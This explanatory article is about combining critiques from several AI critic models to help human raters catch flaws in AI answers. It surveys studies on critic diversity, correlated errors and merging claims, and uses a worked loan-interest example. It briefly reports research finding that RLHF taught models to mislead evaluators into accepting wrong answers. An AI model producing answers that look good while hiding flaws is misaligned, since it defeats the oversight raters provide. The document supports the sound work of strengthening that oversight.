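# Combining critiques from several AI assistants for one human rater

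## What a rater does with AI critiques, and why use more than one

A rater is a person who judges an AI system's answers so that its developer can train or test the system. The rater reads a question and one or more answers, then scores them, picks the better one, or marks each as right or wrong. To test the system, the developer counts how often its answers pass. A standard way to train it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' scores, and then adjusts the system until its answers get high predicted scores. The system learns to produce whatever raters tend to reward, including answers whose flaws they missed.

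Raters' tasks vary widely. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors from the pool that rates answers for OpenAI's ChatGPT reviewed code. They had a median of five years' Python programming experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about fifty minutes to review each piece. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people from an online recruiting site had a much smaller task. They judged whether a single sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini was accurate, with access to the web, and were right 75.1% of the time.

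Raters miss flaws when they run short of time, when the answer depends on a fact they do not know, or when one wrong step appears in a page of correct ones. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note that even experts often struggle to verify an AI's solution in their own field, and that researchers have rarely checked whether people who reject a flawed solution have found the real flaw. Prior beliefs also play a part. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and let them research its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

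Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if people check answers carelessly during training, a model might learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later observed something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer. RLHF did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made the evaluators accept more wrong answers. The false positive rate rose by 24.1% on a reading test and by 18.3% on a programming test.

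### Why a stated flaw is easier to check

One remedy is to give the rater a critic, meaning a model (or one prompt or run of a model) that points out flaws in the answer. The idea is that, as Saunders and colleagues put it, "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". With a critique, the rater can check one specific claim about one line instead of having to suspect every line. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces the company's automated code reviewer, describes a typical case in which the reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

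There is also experimental support, though it needs some discounting. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 annotators answer five sets of exam questions. Some answered from scratch, some first saw two other people's answers, and some saw two answers plus two critiques of them. On the mathematics set, their accuracy was 66%, 83% and 91% respectively, and each question took about 15 minutes in all three conditions. But the annotators who saw critiques had four people's work to draw on. A majority vote of five people answering independently, which takes about the same labour, reached 82%. Annotators with critiques still did better than the vote on all five sets, by roughly 2 to 9 points. The critics in this part of the study were people, not models.

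Checking a critique is not always easier than finding the flaw unaided. McAleese and colleagues observed that contractors may struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims. To check a complaint that the answer leaves something out, the rater may have to reread the whole answer. A false complaint may take longer to check than a true one, because the rater keeps looking for a fault that is not there.

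### One answer, two critiques

Suppose a user is borrowing £1,200 for 18 months at 10% simple interest a year, with a £30 fee due at the end. The user asks an assistant how much they will owe and how much to put aside each month. The assistant replies that 10% of £1,200 is £120, so the user will owe 1320 pounds, or £110 a month. It also says that with simple interest, each year's interest is added to the loan and earns interest itself.

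The answer has four flaws. It gets the interest wrong (18 months' interest is £180), omits the fee, divides the total by 12 instead of 18 to get £110 a month, and closes with a remark that describes compound interest. The correct total is £1,410, or about £78 a month. Two critics now review the answer.

| Point | Critic A | Critic B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interest covers 12 months, not 18 | reports it | reports it | flaw |
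| The last remark describes compound interest | reports it | | flaw |
| The sum fails unless the yearly rate becomes a monthly one first | reports it | | false claim |
| The monthly figure divides by 12, not 18 | | reports it | flaw |
| The answer writes money in two styles | | reports it | nitpick |
| The £30 fee is missing | | | flaw that neither reports |

A critique is everything one critic writes about one answer, and a claim is a statement in a critique that one particular thing is wrong. A flaw is a real fault in the answer, whether or not any critic reports it. A false claim is a claim about a fault the answer doesn't have; McAleese and colleagues call these hallucinated bugs. A nitpick is a true claim about a fault too minor to affect the rating.

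Recall is the share of the real flaws that the claims cover, and precision is the share of the claims that are true. Critic A covers two of the four flaws (50% recall), and two of its three claims are true (67% precision). Critic B also has 50% recall, but its precision is 100%, since its nitpick is true and precision doesn't depend on importance. Combining the critiques and counting the shared claim once gives the rater five claims, four of them true, which cover three of the four flaws. Recall is now 75% and precision is 80%. The rater has to read five claims instead of three, and none of them mentions the fee.

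Outside invented examples, researchers have to measure precision and recall differently. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. People examined its 316 claims about 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Measuring recall requires a complete list of flaws, which nobody has for a real paper, so the researchers planted 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60% of them.

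Precision also depends on what counts as a correct report. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, compared the bugs that AI agents reported in 20 software projects with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers went on to fix. In the main comparison of ten models, at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched the maintainers' list. Yet a panel of AI judges, checked against a human grader, judged 84% of the unmatched reports to be real bugs. The researchers estimated that, at their current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least a decade. A rater can likewise get a list of claims that are nearly all true but mostly irrelevant.

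### Why one critique is not enough

Part of the reason is chance. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same critic can critique the same answer differently on a second run. For the two models that Paina and colleagues reran, only 57% and 63% of one run's findings turned up in another. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five set-ups of Anthropic's Claude models five times each over the same small programs, looking for security holes. They compared the results with a reference list produced by a security scanner that Snyk sells. The findings that changed between runs were mostly ones not on the list. When a model reported a hole on the list, it usually did so in all five runs (134 of 158 cases), but 80 of the 161 reports that were not on the list appeared only once.

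However, a problem reported in every run may still not be real. In one program, all 25 runs reported a database attack through a function that only prints its input and doesn't use a database. In another, all 25 reported a vulnerability that was probably real but missing from the list.

Other misses are systematic, so rerunning the critic doesn't help. Both set-ups of Claude Opus 4.6 missed every case of one kind of security hole, a missing defence against forged requests from other websites, while both set-ups of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it every time. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) calls a defect a blind spot if one reviewing model misses it and another catches it. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did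 not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

Studies disagree on whether a second model reliably adds much. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), a test of automated code review, a significant portion of the valid comments came from a single model, and only 11 comments came from three models at once. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), however, five code-review models largely caught the same bugs, a second model mainly added its own false claims, and no model found anything on 19 of 150 samples. Models also tended to name the same limitations when reviewing papers in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), whereas human experts named different and complementary ones. More critics can make up for bad luck and one model's habits,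 but they cannot do much about a flaw that all current models overlook, such as the missing fee in the loan example.

### From several critiques to one list

Using several critiques also brings repetition, contradictions and more false claims, so the critiques need processing before the rater sees them. Commercial code reviewers already do this. *Bug bot efficiency*, a user's post on the forum of the code-editor company Cursor, quotes the company's description of an early version of its reviewer. The system made eight passes over the code in different orders, grouped similar bugs, used a majority vote to remove those found in only one pass, and had a validator model check the rest for false positives. The general sequence has seven steps, and each can fail differently.

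1. Run the critics on the same answer. If they share a blind spot, the extra critiques add reading and no new flaws.
2. Split each critique into single claims. A poor split can leave a true and a false statement in one item, which the rater then has to accept or reject whole.
3. Merge claims about the same flaw into one entry, often with an aggregator, a model that reads several critiques and writes one combined list. Two flaws that sound alike may collapse into one, as could easily happen to the two "12, not 18" claims about the loan.
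4. Select which entries to keep: all of them (the union rule), only those that every critic made (the intersection rule), or those that at least k of n critics made (a vote threshold). A strict rule discards flaws that one critic alone found, and a loose one lets false claims through.
5. Verify each surviving claim against the answer or its context. The checker is often another model, which may reject a true claim or pass a plausible false one.
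6. Rank the claims by severity. A bad ranking puts the serious flaw underneath the nitpicks.
7. Show the result to the rater. The rater may accept a false claim on trust, which is a form of over-reliance, or may give up halfway because the reading burden (the time and attention that the claims demand) is too great.

The order of the steps is only partly fixed. Different wordings of a claim must be grouped before anyone can count votes for it, but verification can come earlier or later. In Anthropic's reviewer, a team of agents searches in parallel, verifies the findings before ranking them, and then posts one overview comment along with notes on specific lines. A person still decides whether to approve the change. Each review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so extra critics cost money even before anyone reads their critiques.

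Choosing what to show the rater is the last step, and it deserves as much care as the others. Raters relied too much on the AI when Jain and colleagues showed them its verdict and confidence, but not when they showed only the search results and quoted evidence.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Very few experiments run this whole sequence and end with a human rater. The OpenAI experiments of 2022 and 2024 gave people the output of one critic model. Wen, Lou and colleagues gave people two critiques side by side without merging them. *EduPanel* (2026) comes closer in one respect. Its 12 experts rated teaching videos without AI help, then again with the scores and reasons of a three-agent AI judge. The researchers had deliberately falsified some of those scores. The experts did not, however, see a combined list of flaws. Cost is one explanation for the gap. McAleese and colleagues wrote that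 the ideal experiment would collect all the training data again at each balance of precision and recall, which they judged prohibitively expensive.

Most of the evidence on individual steps therefore comes from neighbouring fields. Automated code review and bug finding offer the largest numbers and often a reference list of known bugs, but usually no rater. AI review of research papers is closer to judging long prose answers. In literature screening, where reviewers search many abstracts for relevant studies, researchers have had to decide how to combine several yes-or-no judgements when missing a study is a serious error. In studies of people who take advice from several AIs, a human does make the final decision, but the advice is often only a verdict, with no stated flaw to check.

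## Choosing critics that find different flaws

An extra critic is useful only if it finds flaws that the other critics miss. Developers have five main ways to make critics differ, and each also changes something else about the critic.

| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | the random choices the model makes as it writes | knowledge, instructions and material |
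| Fresh session | the critic no longer sees the conversation that produced the answer | knowledge and habits |
| Different prompt or role | what the critic looks for and how readily it complains | knowledge and material |
| Different information | what the critic can compare the answer with | knowledge and habits |
| Different model | training, knowledge, habits and ability, all at once | whatever the two models have in common |

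Developers can combine these methods, but then it becomes hard to say which one made the difference.

### Measuring how different two critics are

The usual measure is overlap, or the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws both critics found divided by the number at least one of them found. In the loan example, critics A and B each found two of the four flaws and had one in common. Together they found three, so their overlap is 1/3.

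Overlap can mislead because it depends on how many flaws each critic finds. Suppose one critic finds 60 flaws and another finds 20, all of them among the 60. Their overlap is 1/3, the same as for the loan critics, but the second critic adds nothing. It helps to also measure the share of each critic's findings that the other misses. The loan critics each miss half of what the other finds. In the second pair, the critic that finds 20 flaws misses two thirds of the other's findings, while the critic that finds 60 misses none.

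A third figure is the joint recall to expect from two critics, A and B, if B is just as likely to find a flaw that A missed as one that A found. Call their recalls rA and rB. B then finds rB of the flaws that A missed, which adds rB × (1 − rA) to A's recall, so the expected joint recall is rA + rB − rA·rB. For the loan critics this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 75%, which equals their actual joint recall.

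Real critics tend to fall short of this figure, partly because their training overlaps and partly because some flaws are harder to find than others. Even two critics with nothing in common would both catch an obvious error and both miss a subtle omission. A shortfall therefore doesn't prove that the critics share a blind spot.

### Running the same critic again

The simplest method is to run one critic several times and rely on chance for it to find different flaws. Dong (2026) measured how well this works in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote solutions to programming exercises. Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra then read each program eight times, without seeing the hidden tests, and decided each time whether to block it.

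A single reading blocked 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Eight readings blocked 30.0% between them, and the eighth still added about two points. If the readings had missed defects independently, they would have blocked about 60%. Repeated readings also add mistakes, and GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 16.0% of the correct programs at least once. Dong counted blocked programs, not individual claims, so a program blocked for the wrong reason counts as a catch.

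Rerunning a critic helps only if its runs can differ. Dong also tested a model from the same company as the model that wrote the programs, with its temperature (how randomly it picks words) set to zero. Its verdict varied between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs, and the eighth reading added 0.23 points. Dong could not tell how much of this was due to the temperature and how much to the model.

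### Starting a fresh session

Sometimes the critic is the same model that wrote the answer. A developer can ask it to review its work in the same conversation or in a new session that contains only the answer. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared these options. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song scored the model's reviews by F1, a combination of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two.

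Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, and Song could not establish that the new session scored higher than that. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new session. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the advantage came from one run out of three, and that the records of one same-conversation run might not be unedited model output. So there is good reason to use a new session for a second review, but much less evidence that it matters for the first.

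Song suggests that the earlier conversation anchors the model's judgement, though the experiment didn't measure this. A new session also doesn't seem to change which errors the model finds. In Song's later experiment on second models, a new-session review and a same-conversation review overlapped by 59.9%, which is between the overlap for two new-session reviews (52.2%) and for two same-conversation reviews (61.8%).

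### Changing the prompt or assigning a role

Instructions can change a critic a good deal. Dong added one sentence to the reviewing rules, telling the model to find what the visible tests do not cover. On a set of 56 defective programs, a single reading blocked 25 with the added sentence and 10 without it. On the full set of 110 defective and 150 correct programs, the sentence raised recall by 30.9 points and the share of correct programs blocked by 20.7 points. It seems to have made the model look in new places and also object more readily. Comparing the two prompts by recall alone would miss the increase in blocked correct programs.

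Assigning roles to critics has a weaker record. *MARS* (2025) told some reviewing models to be conservative and others to be aggressive when judging answers to test questions. Accuracy didn't improve, apart from a marginal gain on one general-knowledge test. *MARS* concluded that the reviews already varied because of ordinary randomness and that the roles added little variation. Aggressive reviewers also tended to criticise correct answers, which sometimes led the model that combined the reviews to change those answers to wrong ones.

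Song's results for roles look better, but they may overstate the benefit. Three models each audited two programming libraries for security problems in the roles of attacker, defender and software architect. One model's findings in two different roles had a mean overlap of 0.228. Two different models in the same role overlapped less, at 0.152. Song did not check whether the findings were real, and invented problems lower the overlap just as new discoveries do. Song also gives no figure for one model running twice in the same role, so some of this variety may be due to chance.

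*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar gap between prompts and models in a panel of 21 AI judge set-ups that checked product data for online shops. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The researchers concluded that a new prompt added little compared with a new family.

Changing a critic's whole procedure does more to vary its findings than changing its role. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models inside two systems that review research papers. OpenAIReview reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary, while 'coarse gives different sections to different agents and then edits their comments. For each of three models, the two systems mostly commented on different paragraphs, with an overlap between 0.11 and 0.16. But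 the systems were not equally good at finding errors. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAIReview found 55.8% of a set of planted errors and 'coarse found 20.7%.

### Giving critics different information

A critic can check an answer only against the information it is given, so one that receives the loan answer without the user's question cannot notice the missing £30 fee. But withholding the question may still help. When Song gave outside models the finished work without the original request, F1 rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and barely changed for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance. One possible explanation is that a critic with the request tends to check the work against it and look no further. Using one critic with the question and one without would cover both possibilities.

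Too much context can also produce false claims. In another of Dong's experiments, a model reviewed single steps of scientific programs. When its instructions opened with the whole problem, it blocked 68.7% of the correct steps over eight readings, sometimes on the grounds that one step didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the task around the individual step, that figure fell to 36.0%, but the share of defective steps blocked also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

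Critics can also divide the material. Paina and colleagues told coding agents to search an entire code repository, and the agents found under 1% of the reference bugs. When the researchers split each repository into small groups of files and gave each group to a separate session, recall rose roughly tenfold. Each session still had access to the whole repository and a document describing the project. The same approach should work for a long answer, as long as each critic sees enough of the rest to notice contradictions between parts.

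Another option is to let critics look things up. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), agents search the literature before they review a paper, and their searches differ from run to run. The resulting reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of variety, compared with at most 0.25 for the other automated systems and 0.43 for committees of human reviewers. The researchers hypothesize that the different searches caused the extra variety.

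The most independent second opinion may come from an ordinary program. Dong gave 140 faulty data items to a model and a validator, a program that checks data against its documentation. The validator caught 92 and the model caught 65. Together they caught 112, close to the roughly 114 expected if their misses were independent. In Dong's test of reported results, a program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own records. It caught none of the 25 reports whose records contained the same false result throughout, while the model flagged 23 of them. For a rater, the equivalent would be checking the loan with a calculator or running the code.

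Using a variety of critics does not help when the needed information is missing. The first three model families that Dong tried never blocked 57 of the 110 defective programs, however often they read them. Two models that Dong used as judges agreed that in 44 of those 57, the exercise's description did not specify the right behaviour. Adding three more families reduced the number of programs never blocked to 32, after 40 readings in all.

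### Using a different model

Song's later experiment gives the most detailed comparison of same-model and different-model critics. It used the same 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors. Critics reviewed each piece three times under each of ten conditions, for 900 sessions. In four conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work. In the other six, the critic was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. Song excluded 14 failed sessions and the 30 sessions from the same-conversation run that had doubtful records.

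The main comparison holds the number of reviews at two. Each review ran in a new session with only the finished work as input.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews is statistically significant and holds whichever runs are paired. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, but the worst mixed pair (44.7%) still beat the best Claude pair (42.7%).

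The lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews is about four points and not significant, so GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. It found 64 errors in one review, as many as Claude found in two reviews. GPT-5.4 is also from a later generation than the Gemini models, which makes it hard to compare companies.

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. Both found 35 of the 85, an overlap of 41.2%. Claude missed 45% of the errors GPT-5.4 found, and GPT-5.4 missed 37.5% of the errors Claude found. If the two had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together, 11 more than they did. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third critic raised the total only to 87.

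The better critic also depended on the material. On code, Claude's new-session reviews of its own work scored higher than any outside model's reviews. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions. Song did not test these differences for significance either, but they suggest that a developer should choose critics separately for each kind of answer.

The experiment has limits that could change the result. A program decided whether each reported problem matched a planted error, partly by looking for shared keywords, and no one checked its decisions by hand. The keywords were mostly Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found, which would make two Claude reviews look worse than they were. The same model wrote the work, planted the errors and served as the baseline critic,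 so the results may not carry over to answers by other models. Song also repeated the comparison on public data from an older benchmark, which used models from early 2024 and asked only whether a whole response contained an error. There, the mixed pair gained only 0.5 points over two same-model reviews, which could easily be chance.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, which covered 71 models, and 42% of the time in the second, which covered 349. Random choice would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models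 also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure they call CAPA. Two good models agree often simply because both are often right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. CAPA corrects for this:

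CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than chance, which is how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Higher scores mean that they make more similar mistakes. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones scored higher, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers.

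Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others as right or wrong. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. If critics behave the same way, a critic needs to differ from the assistant it reviews as well as from the other critics. This is an extrapolation, because the judges gave verdicts and did not look for flaws. The researchers also caution that they found a correlation, and that showing a cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

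Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Other researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. By this formula, the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) count for 2.18, the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) for 3.51, and the 21 set-ups in *SynthAVE* for about 2.6. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so with *SynthAVE*'s average correlation of 0.36, a panel of any size would count for fewer than three independent judges. These shared errors also weaken later steps that count votes.

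These results probably overstate the problem for critics. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and one of them is often the most tempting. A critic that writes freely can object to any part of an answer, so critics have more room to differ, as the 41.2% overlap in Song's experiment shows. But critics may still choose from the same narrow range of faults. Paina and colleagues sorted bugs into 33 types and found that all ten of their models reported a similar mix, which was quite different from the mix of bugs the projects' maintainers fixed. Local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic made up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes.

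### Overlap among reviewers of research papers

Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in research papers from eight fields and ran OpenAIReview on them with six models. On the 24 papers that all six reviewed, the best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors, and the six together found 83.3%. Some of that gain may come from reviewing each paper six times instead of once, rather than from differences between the models.

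The researchers compared which paragraphs Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, and the four smaller models, counted as one critic, commented on. In papers with planted errors, all three critics commented on 31.6% of the paragraphs that at least one of them commented on. In ordinary conference papers, the share was 10.1%. The planted errors seem to have drawn the models to the same places, so tests that use them may make models look more alike than they are in normal use.

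Human and AI reviewers had an overlap of 0.230 across 70 conference papers. On average, they commented on about seven of the same paragraphs per paper. Humans raised about nine further concerns per paper, mostly about the paper as a whole, and the AI systems commented on about 15 paragraphs that no human had picked. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those on matters such as novelty. Reviewers who commented on the same paragraph did not always find the same flaw. In one case, a human asked how a method's efficiency compared with that of its rivals, while the AI objected to a grammatical error.

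In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. When the researchers paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers, the two made the same point about the same thing 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, while the humans had no limit, so the AI reviewers may have concentrated on the most prominent problems. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found that AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, varied less than human ones.

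One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about as many as a second human did (26%). Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things the humans had criticised but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched no human's, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. In the same way, several AI critics will probably lead a rater to most of the weak places in an answer, but the rater may see a different fault there, and should still consider whether the answer as a whole does what the user asked.

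Human reviews can also become less varied. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a model to list the separate problems raised in conference reviews and group the ones that matched. Between ICLR's 2026 and 2027 conferences, the number of problems per review rose from 7.2 to 7.3, but the number of distinct problems in a set of three reviews fell from 19.9 to 19.0. The third review added 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12. Average overlap between two reviews rose from 12.0% to 21.3%. Gusev calculates overlap by dividing the number of shared problems by the length of the shorter list, so these percentages are not comparable with the Jaccard figures above.

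AI-written reviews probably explain part of the rise in overlap. Two reviews that a detector marked as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 points more than two unmarked reviews of the same paper. A common writing style could have made such reviews easier to match, so Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews without changing their content. This raised overlap by less than one point. Overlap also rose among unmarked reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, though some of these may have involved AI use that the detector missed. A model grouped the claims and no person checked the groupings, but three other models produced largely similar ones.

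### When a different critic is a worse one

The most different critic is often not the most useful, because it may find few flaws. Suppose critic A finds 40 of 100 flaws. Critic B also finds 40, including 20 that A missed, while critic C finds only ten, all of which A missed. B then adds twice as many flaws as C. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped less with Claude's new-session reviews than GPT-5.4 did (36.5% against 46.1%), but it found only 20.0% of the errors in an average review, while GPT-5.4 found 38.4%.

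An outside critic also makes false claims. Song sorted the false claims by keyword and attributed 9.4% of those from outside models to gaps in the critic's knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, the second models that mainly added false claims also lowered F1, from 0.365 for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone to between 0.304 and 0.333 for the four pairs.

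Whether a more varied panel is worth its extra false claims depends on how many answers are flawed. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three model families, they caught 48.2% of the defective programs and blocked 36.0% of the correct ones. Eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra had caught 30.0% and blocked 16.0%. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were defective, the larger panel would catch about 18 more defective answers and wrongly object to 180 more good ones. If 500 were defective, it would catch about 91 more and wrongly object to 100 more, which a developer might accept.

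Using a better critic can help more than using a more varied panel. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Terra each read Dong's programs four times, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the defective ones and blocked no more of the correct ones, though Dong labels this comparison exploratory. But a strong critic can still be redundant. Claude Opus 4.7 found 68.1% of the planted errors in Nguyen and colleagues' test, close behind GPT-5.5. Yet per paper, it commented on fewer than one paragraph that no other model had picked, while GPT-5.5 commented on more than six.

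A developer can choose critics by testing them on answers whose flaws are already known. The test would start with the strongest critic, then count the new real flaws and the false claims that each other candidate adds. Dong's data validator would do well in such a test, because it caught 47 faulty items that the model had missed and flagged none of the clean ones.

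## Merging claims that describe the same flaw

To count the new flaws that each critic adds, a developer must decide which claims report the same flaw. That decision also determines how long the rater's list is and how many critics seem to support each entry. It is harder than deleting repeated text, because critics may describe one flaw in different words, and two claims about the same line may report unrelated flaws.

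Merging claims is similar to entity resolution, the database problem of working out which records refer to the same person, shop or product. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists three usual steps: setting aside records that are obviously different, comparing the rest, and combining the matches. Critiques need two more steps, breaking them into claims at the start and writing the entry that the rater reads at the end.

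### The procedure

1. Split each critique into single claims. "The interest is wrong and the last remark is misleading" becomes two claims. When Paina and colleagues had a model turn maintainers' code changes into a list of bugs, they told it to separate bugs that did not share a root cause.
2. Record which critic made each claim, where in the answer it points, what type of flaw it reports, how severe the critic thinks the flaw is, and what fix the critic proposes. The easiest way is to make critics supply these details in a fixed format.
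3. Pick out the pairs of claims that could plausibly match, by location or by similarity of text.
4. Have a model judge whether the two claims in each pair report the same flaw.
5. Put matching claims into groups.
6. Write one entry for each group, and keep a record of the claims and critics behind it.

Step 3 mainly saves money. *AACR-Bench* compares only comments on the same block of changed code. This costs little, but it can never match a cause reported in one block with its effect reported in another. Paina and colleagues instead compute six similarity scores for each pair, covering line numbers, the meaning of the descriptions, and shared words, names and function calls in the code. A pair goes forward if any score reaches its threshold, and some thresholds are very low (an overlap of 0.02 is enough for line numbers). In a test on 17,177 pairs, this filter removed 97.3% of them, and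 the judging model labeled none of the removed pairs a match.

For a single answer, the filter may not be worth using. Thirty claims make 435 pairs, and Paina and colleagues paid about half a cent per pair their model judged, so judging every pair would cost about $2.40. The filter starts to matter when a developer processes thousands of answers. At any scale, word overlap is a poor substitute for the judging step. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a study of AI code review, warns that word-overlap measures undercount valid comments because reviewers describe similar defects in different ways.

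Step 4 depends on the question the model has to answer. *AACR-Bench* has its model decide whether two comments "express the same concern or suggestion", and takes the majority of five answers. Paina and colleagues instead ask whether fixing the root cause of one bug would also fix the other. *One note in three* (2026), which examines errors in medical notes written by AI, similarly groups two findings if correcting the note once would resolve both. The one-fix test is easier to apply consistently because it refers to something the rater could do.

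Evidence from a different field suggests that keeping only the best-written claim in step 6 and deleting the others loses information. *VL-Dedup* (2026), which removes duplicates from collections of captioned images, tested a policy of keeping one record per group. Two AI auditors checked the deletions for lost facts. Both found a loss in 70 of the 187 deletions, and at least one did in 141. A merged entry can combine the details instead. It can also keep the sources, as a prompt in *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) shows. The model must list the original issues behind each final one, account for every issue it received, and give a reason for each merge. The prompt also tells the model not to force unrelated errors together, but it caps the final list at 15 issues, which could push the model to do so when the original list is long.

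### Six claims about the loan

Suppose a third critic, C, also reviews the loan answer. The table leaves out A's false claim about monthly rates and B's nitpick about how amounts of money are written, because neither matches another critic's claim.

| Claim | What the critic wrote | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The £120 is 12 months' interest, but the loan lasts 18 months | first sentence |
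| A2 | The closing remark describes compound interest | last sentence |
| B1 | The total should be £1,380, not £1,320 | first sentence |
| B2 | The £110 a month comes from dividing by 12, not 18 | first sentence |
| C1 | The answer uses 12 months where it should use 18 | nowhere in particular |
| C2 | The total should include interest on the first year's interest, as the closing remark explains | both sentences |

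A1 and B1 share no key words, but they have the same cause. Charging interest for 18 months raises it to £180 and the total to £1,380, so one correction resolves both claims. A1 and B2 look much more alike, since both are about the same sentence and a 12 that should be an 18, but they describe different flaws. If the assistant corrected only the interest, it would still divide by 12 and tell the user to put aside £115 a month.

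C1 could describe A1's flaw, B2's flaw or both. C2 contradicts A2, because one critic thinks the remark is wrong and the other thinks the sum is wrong for not following it. The user's loan has simple interest, so C2 is false.

| Grouping | Entries the rater sees | Critics behind each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | interest covers 12 months; monthly figure divides by 12; remark describes compound interest; total should compound | A and B, possibly C; B, possibly C; A; C |
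| Too much merging | the answer uses 12 months instead of 18; the answer is confused about compound interest | A, B and C; A and C |
| Too little merging | all six claims | one each |

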